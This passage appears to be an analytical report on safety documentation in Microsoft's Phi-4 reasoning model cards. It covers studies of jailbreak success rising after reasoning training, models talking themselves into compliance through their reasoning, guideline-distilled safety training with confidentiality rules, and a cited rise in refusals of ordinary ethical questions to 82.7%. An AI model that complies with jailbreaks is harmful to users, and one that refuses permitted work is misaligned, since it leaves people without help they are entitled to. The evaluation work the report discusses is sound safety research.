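| Yong and Bach | Nine reasoning models, including Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Under 5% | 60–95% |
| *Safety Tax* | Qwen 32B | Harmful score | 16.7 | 60.4 |
| Kini and colleagues | Distilled models | Successful attacks on HADES | 20% | 80% |

Each study finds a much higher rate after reasoning training than before it, though the rates are not comparable between rows because the prompts and graders differ. The result for distilled models is especially relevant to Phi-4-mini-reasoning because its first two training stages were distillation.

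Kini and colleagues also tested models after SFT on reasoning examples, and not every measure got worse. With neutral prompts, the share of stereotyped responses barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.5%. When prompts pushed the models towards bias against a particular group, the share fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. When prompts encouraged the models to leak personal data, they did so in 88.2% of cases, down from 96.5%. But the average toxicity score of their responses to neutral prompts rose from 17.7% to 41.9%.

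The SFT models also started to refuse ordinary questions. On short ethical judgments, the refusal rate rose from 0.5% to 82.7%. Reasoning training can therefore raise or lower refusal rates, so Phi-4-Mini's rates of 20.8% on harmless prompts and 93.5% on harmful ones may not apply to Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

Researchers agree less about how the chain of thought affects safety. Yong and Bach cite SafeChain (Jiang et al., 2025), which found that reasoning models became much safer when they were prevented from thinking before they answered. This fits the self-jailbreaking explanation. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found a smaller effect from switching thinking on and off in four models. The usual outcome, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning, thinking tended to increase compliance.

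Reasoning training could still be harmful despite the small effect. Ri and colleagues used models that had already gone through it, so their experiment cannot detect a loss that affects both settings. They could also predict the outcome fairly well from a model's internal state at the first token of its thinking, which suggests that, at least in these models, most of the decision comes before the written reasoning.

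*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that models differ in when during their reasoning a refusal is determined. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whether the model refused depended heavily on the opening sentence of the chain of thought, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the outcome developed more gradually. The researchers warn that results from distilled models may not apply to models trained in other ways. Phi-4-mini-reasoning was trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning, so it is hard to know which pattern it follows.

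### How hard the loss is to repair

Yong and Bach restored refusals in s1.1-7B by retraining it with only 50 added examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. This cut its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9% without hurting its reasoning scores. A Llama model's rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. The protection was weaker against a varied collection of jailbreaks, where the two models still gave harmful answers to about 20% and 25% of prompts.

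Other attempts went less well. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on ordinary safety answers distilled from a reasoning model, and the rate of harmful answers stayed high. The paper attributes this to flaws in the examples, such as reasoning that wavers over whether to help. *Safety Tax* found that safety training on the SafeChain dataset after reasoning training significantly lowered a model's reasoning scores. Yong and Bach may have avoided both problems because they based their examples on written safety policies and mixed those examples into the reasoning training.

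If the data that Microsoft reused from Phi-4-Mini included safety examples, they did not protect Phi-4-mini-reasoning the way the 50 examples protected s1.1-7B. This may be because Phi-4-Mini's examples probably lacked long chains of thought, so they would not have taught the model how to reason towards a refusal.

### Does a small mathematics model need less testing?

Phi-4-mini-reasoning's small size and focus on mathematics arguably reduce the need for safety testing. A model of 3.8 billion parameters stores little factual knowledge, so its instructions for doing harm are likely to be vague or wrong. Someone looking for dangerous information would also gain little from choosing it, because other open models in Yong and Bach's study, some of them much larger, had similarly high rates of harmful answers. It would be reasonable for Microsoft to skip the expensive expert tests that developers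 run on their most capable models, such as those for help with biological weapons.

The argument is weaker for everyday harms. A model does not need much knowledge to write hateful text or respond badly to someone who mentions self-harm. Microsoft suggests the model for education and tutoring, where many users could be children, and a student may well type something other than a mathematics problem. Because the weights are open, people can run the model on their own devices without the filters an online service might add. Microsoft advises developers to use safety classifiers, but developers cannot tell from the card alone how much harmful content those classifiers would need to catch.

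In any case, a low level of risk would justify running fewer tests, but not withholding the results of the tests Microsoft ran. Microsoft could have reported defect rates for Phi-4-mini-reasoning in a small table, as it did for Phi-4-Mini two months earlier.

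## How the card compares with the Phi-4-reasoning cards

Microsoft introduced Phi-4-mini-reasoning in the blog post *One year of Phi*, together with Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, two 14-billion-parameter models built from Phi-4. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with supervised fine-tuning on worked answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. It then trained that model further with a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

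Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Model Card* (2025) is nearly identical to Hugging Face's *Phi-4-reasoning-plus*, a user's copy of the card for the other 14B model. The cards for these two larger models contain much more about safety than the mini card.

| | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.8 billion | 14 billion |
| Teacher model | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
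| Context length | 128,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Training data | Mathematics, about 30 billion tokens | Mathematics, science, code and safety, about 8.3 billion distinct tokens |
| Safety training | Described only for the Phi-4 family | SFT on safety prompts |
| Red-teaming | Mentioned only in a heading | By Microsoft's AI Red Team |
| Safety results in the card | None | Toxigen scores |
| Limitations listed | 8 | 6 |

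The mini card names its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. The 14B cards refer only to "LLM-generated responses" and mention o3-mini only as a competitor in the results tables, though the Phi-4-reasoning technical report and the data summary name it as the teacher.

### Safety training with hidden guidelines

Abdin and colleagues tried reasoning training on the finished Phi-4 and on an earlier version that had not yet had its general post-training. The two did about equally well on reasoning tests, but the finished model did slightly better on safety, so the researchers chose it as the starting point.

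They then added safety examples to the reasoning data, in three steps. They collected a varied set of safety prompts, drawing on earlier Microsoft work that included Phi-4 itself. They attached detailed written guidelines to each prompt and had o3-mini respond, with its reasoning included. Finally, they deleted the guidelines and trained Phi-4-reasoning on the bare prompts and the responses. In symbols, this part of the training minimises

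$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid g,\,x)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $g$ the guidelines, $y$ the teacher's response and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The teacher sees $g$ and the student does not, so the student can only match the responses by behaving as if it had the guidelines.

Suppose a user asks how much of an adult medicine to give a child. Guidelines on sensitive topics and on the limits of the model's knowledge might lead o3-mini to explain the danger and recommend a pharmacist. Phi-4-reasoning is then trained on only the question and that response, so it learns to respond the same way without the guidelines. This is useful for an open-weight model, because developers who download it don't have to supply the guidelines, and users can't remove them by editing the prompt.

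As a side effect of this method, Phi-4-reasoning tends to repeat versions of the guidelines in its chain of thought, probably because the teacher's reasoning referred to them. Abdin and colleagues call the effect on safety an open research question. The habit might help the model reason its way to a refusal. But it also shows an attacker which rules the model is meant to follow, and the model may still break a rule it has repeated.

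The guidelines included rules to keep both the guidelines and the chain of thought confidential, and the researchers taught the model to reveal neither in its final answer. This is useful for applications that display only the answer, but it keeps little secret in an open-weight model, whose users can read everything it writes. In the 14B cards, Microsoft lists the two confidentiality rules but doesn't mention that the model repeats the guidelines. The mini card doesn't cover risks in the chain of thought, although users can also see Phi-4-mini-reasoning's reasoning.

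The recipe resembles the repair that Yong and Bach later tested on s1.1-7B, but it doesn't guarantee that the larger models refuse reliably. Ri and colleagues found that thinking tended to make Phi-4-reasoning more compliant. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also went through 90 more steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, which rewarded correct answers, suitable length and proper formatting but not safe behaviour.

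### What Microsoft tested

According to the 14B cards, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company describes as independent, tested the models by imitating ordinary users in single exchanges and longer conversations to look for risky behaviour. It also attacked the models' safety training with jailbreaks and with attempts to obtain hateful, violent or sexual content, material on self-harm, and copyrighted text.

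Microsoft doesn't report what the red team found. It refers readers to the technical report for more on safety, but the safety section there doesn't describe the team's work. The paragraph is identical in both cards except for the model's name, so it is unclear how thoroughly the team tested each model. Still, both cards report that people tried to break the models, while the mini card mentions no such testing.

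Abdin and colleagues also ran an automated test, similar to the Azure evaluation, that used simulated conversations to measure how often Phi-4-reasoning was jailbroken, produced harmful content or leaked intellectual property. They report a "minor regression" from Phi-4, without figures or a breakdown by category. Microsoft left this result out of the card, though the card does report that the model got better at detecting toxic text.

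If "minor" is accurate, Phi-4-reasoning kept far more of its safety training than the models in Yong and Bach's study, including Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The guideline-based examples are a plausible reason, but the 14B model also differs in size, teacher and starting point, and the two groups used different tests. Abdin and colleagues added the safety data only in the last of a series of training experiments, so they could have measured its effect by comparing defect rates before and after that step. The comparison they present uses reasoning and coding scores instead.

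The Phi-4-reasoning cards acknowledge the weakness of automated judging. Reasoning models often restate a problem or explore hypothetical cases, and a judge may misclassify such passages as harmful. It may also miss biased assumptions in a long chain of thought. The same problems could affect the Azure evaluation of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, but the mini card doesn't mention them or explain whether the judge read the whole response or only the final answer.

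### What the Toxigen scores measure

Toxigen is a set of toxic and neutral statements about 13 groups of people, with an emphasis on hate speech that contains no obvious slurs. The model has to classify each statement. Abdin and colleagues give the percentage it classified correctly:

| Model | Toxic statements | Neutral statements |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 72.6 | 90.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 86.7 | 84.7 |
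| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 77.3 | 90.5 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 88.7 |

The test includes neutral statements because a model could otherwise score well by labelling every mention of a minority group as toxic. A filter using such a model would remove harmless posts by and about those groups, a problem the researchers call erasure. Phi-4-reasoning catches many more toxic statements than Phi-4 but wrongly flags 15.3% of the neutral ones, up from 10.0%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus improves on Phi-4 on both kinds of statement, though by only half a percentage point on the neutral ones.

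Abdin and colleagues prefer Phi-4-reasoning for content moderation because its scores are more even. Whether it is the better choice depends on how common toxic posts are. If 100 of 10,000 posts are toxic, Phi-4-reasoning would catch about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 1,515 neutral posts. Phi-4-reasoning-plus would catch about 77 and wrongly flag about 940. A moderator with little time might well choose Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

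The Toxigen scores don't measure how often the models write toxic text themselves. Yong and Bach found that a model can recognise harm and still cause it. Toxigen is the only safety test with scores in the 14B cards, so those cards don't contain a defect rate either.

### Errors and omissions in the 14B cards

In the 14B cards, Microsoft writes that each model "is designed and tested for math reasoning only", the same sentence as in the mini card. This describes the larger models much less accurately. Just above it, Microsoft recommends them for general-purpose AI systems that need reasoning and logic. The 16 benchmarks listed further down cover coding, calendar planning, mazes, information retrieval and instruction following, and only AIME and OmniMath consist of competition mathematics. A developer who took the sentence literally would rule out coding, which Microsoft trained the models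 to do.

Both cards also misdescribe the training. The mini card omits the reinforcement learning used to train Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The Phi-4-reasoning card lists reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning, which Abdin and colleagues trained with SFT alone.

Some scores differ between the card and the technical report. Phi-4-reasoning scores 75.3% on AIME 2024 in the card and 74.6% in the report. The difference is about one correct answer across five runs of 30 problems, far smaller than the variation between runs. On GPQA Diamond, Phi-4-reasoning scores 65.8% in the card and 67.1% in the report.

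Differences in the competitors' scores affect the comparison more. In the card, Phi-4-reasoning-plus ties with o3-mini on AIME 2025 at 78.0%. In the report, o3-mini leads with 82.5% at its high-effort setting, while the card doesn't specify a setting. Another difference works against Microsoft, since OpenAI's o1 scores 75.3% in the card but only 71.4% in the report.

The six limitations in the 14B cards correspond to six of the eight in the mini card. The 14B cards omit the advice to test for gaps in other languages and the warning about very long conversations. In place of the first, Microsoft states that the larger models are not meant for multilingual use. The second omission is harder to justify, since Abdin and colleagues warn that the 32,000-token context may make it difficult for Phi-4-reasoning to stay consistent over many turns.

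The warning about elections has the same wording in all three cards, so it is more likely to be standard text than a test result for the mini model. Microsoft could still have found the same weakness in each model.

Abdin and colleagues also list limitations specific to reasoning models. Phi-4-reasoning can give an answer that contradicts its chain of thought, and it sometimes exceeds its context window and loses part of the response. None of the three cards includes either warning. Both would be relevant to a student who uses a model to check a proof.

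The 14B cards are more specific about safeguards. In them, Microsoft "highly" recommends services such as Azure AI Content Safety, its own product for filtering harmful text. In the mini card, it suggests only safety classifiers or custom solutions, although mini is the model it proposes for tutoring.

### The data summaries

The data summary for Phi-4-reasoning, dated 24 November 2025, uses the same form as the mini models' shared summary, but it describes the data more usefully because it covers a single model. Microsoft lists public websites, existing datasets, licensed collections and synthetic problems as sources of prompts, and names o3-mini as the source of the responses.

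Microsoft says it made commercial licensing agreements with rights holders but doesn't name them. The mini card mentions no licensed source. When asked whether it had obtained other private datasets from third parties, Microsoft replies that the information "cannot be provided due to unavailability of the underlying data", and gives loss, corruption and access limits as examples of possible causes. The general wording suggests a standard reply, but it is a strange one for a model that Microsoft had released only seven months earlier. Contracts or purchase records would show whether the company had obtained such datasets, even if the data itself were unavailable.

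Reviewers at the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses the openness of AI models, call Microsoft's data summary "limited" but accept that the model card provides the required information. Their entry lists Phi-4-reasoning as the version for end users but links to the card and data summary of the original Phi-4, so their verdict is of little use for judging the Phi-4-reasoning documents.

### Why the cards might differ

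Microsoft has not explained the differences, so any explanation is inference. Separate teams are the most likely cause. The 14B cards list Microsoft Research as the developer, while the mini card lists no group, and the first two names on the report by Xu and colleagues do not appear on the Phi-4-reasoning report. Each team may have adapted the documents it already had. The 14B team had also included safety examples in its reasoning data, so it had a method to describe.

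Microsoft may also have judged that a smaller model needed less testing. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the card for Phi-4-mini-instruct, which is just as small, describes red-teaming and simulated hostile conversations. Phi-4-mini-reasoning didn't take less compute to train, either. According to the cards, its training took 128 Nvidia H100 chips for two days, or 256 chip-days, compared with 80 for Phi-4-reasoning. The restriction to mathematics doesn't explain the difference either, since all three cards contain it.

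### Later Phi cards

Microsoft released the faster Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning in July 2025. NVIDIA's *Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning Overview* (2025), an edited version of Microsoft's card, repeats the mini card's two safety paragraphs with only the model's name changed. It also repeats the eight limitations and the circular advice to consult the card for more on safety. A user's copy of Microsoft's own card on Hugging Face has the same "math reasoning only" sentence.

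Other parts improved in NVIDIA's version. It replaces the unsupported claim about multilingual ability with one about mathematics and science, gives a plausible training date of May 2025, and uses a temperature of 0.6 in the sample code. But it still describes GPQA Diamond as a mathematics test.

The reused safety text is even less informative for Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning. Microsoft built this model on a new base model with a different architecture, pre-trained on 5 trillion tokens, so Phi-4-Mini's safety results are weak evidence of how safe it is. In the announcement, Microsoft includes the new model among those with "robust" safety post-training but gives no results.

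Microsoft's March 2026 card, *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B*, does contain safety results for a model that adds image understanding to Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft trained the model on examples of refusals, both with and without a chain of thought, and ran automated red-teaming on Azure. The card reports defect rates of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images.

A developer can learn more from these two numbers than from the mini card's whole safety section, for instance that images need extra care. They are still hard to interpret, because Microsoft gives no sample size, severity threshold or comparison with another model. If the 1.4% came from seven harmful replies out of 500, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 2.9%. Microsoft doesn't mention its AI Red Team in this card, and it left an unfilled placeholder, "RRRR_nnnn", where the name of the training data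 document should be. The list of limitations has shrunk to four. The election warning is gone, and Microsoft doesn't explain whether it fixed the problem or stopped testing for it.
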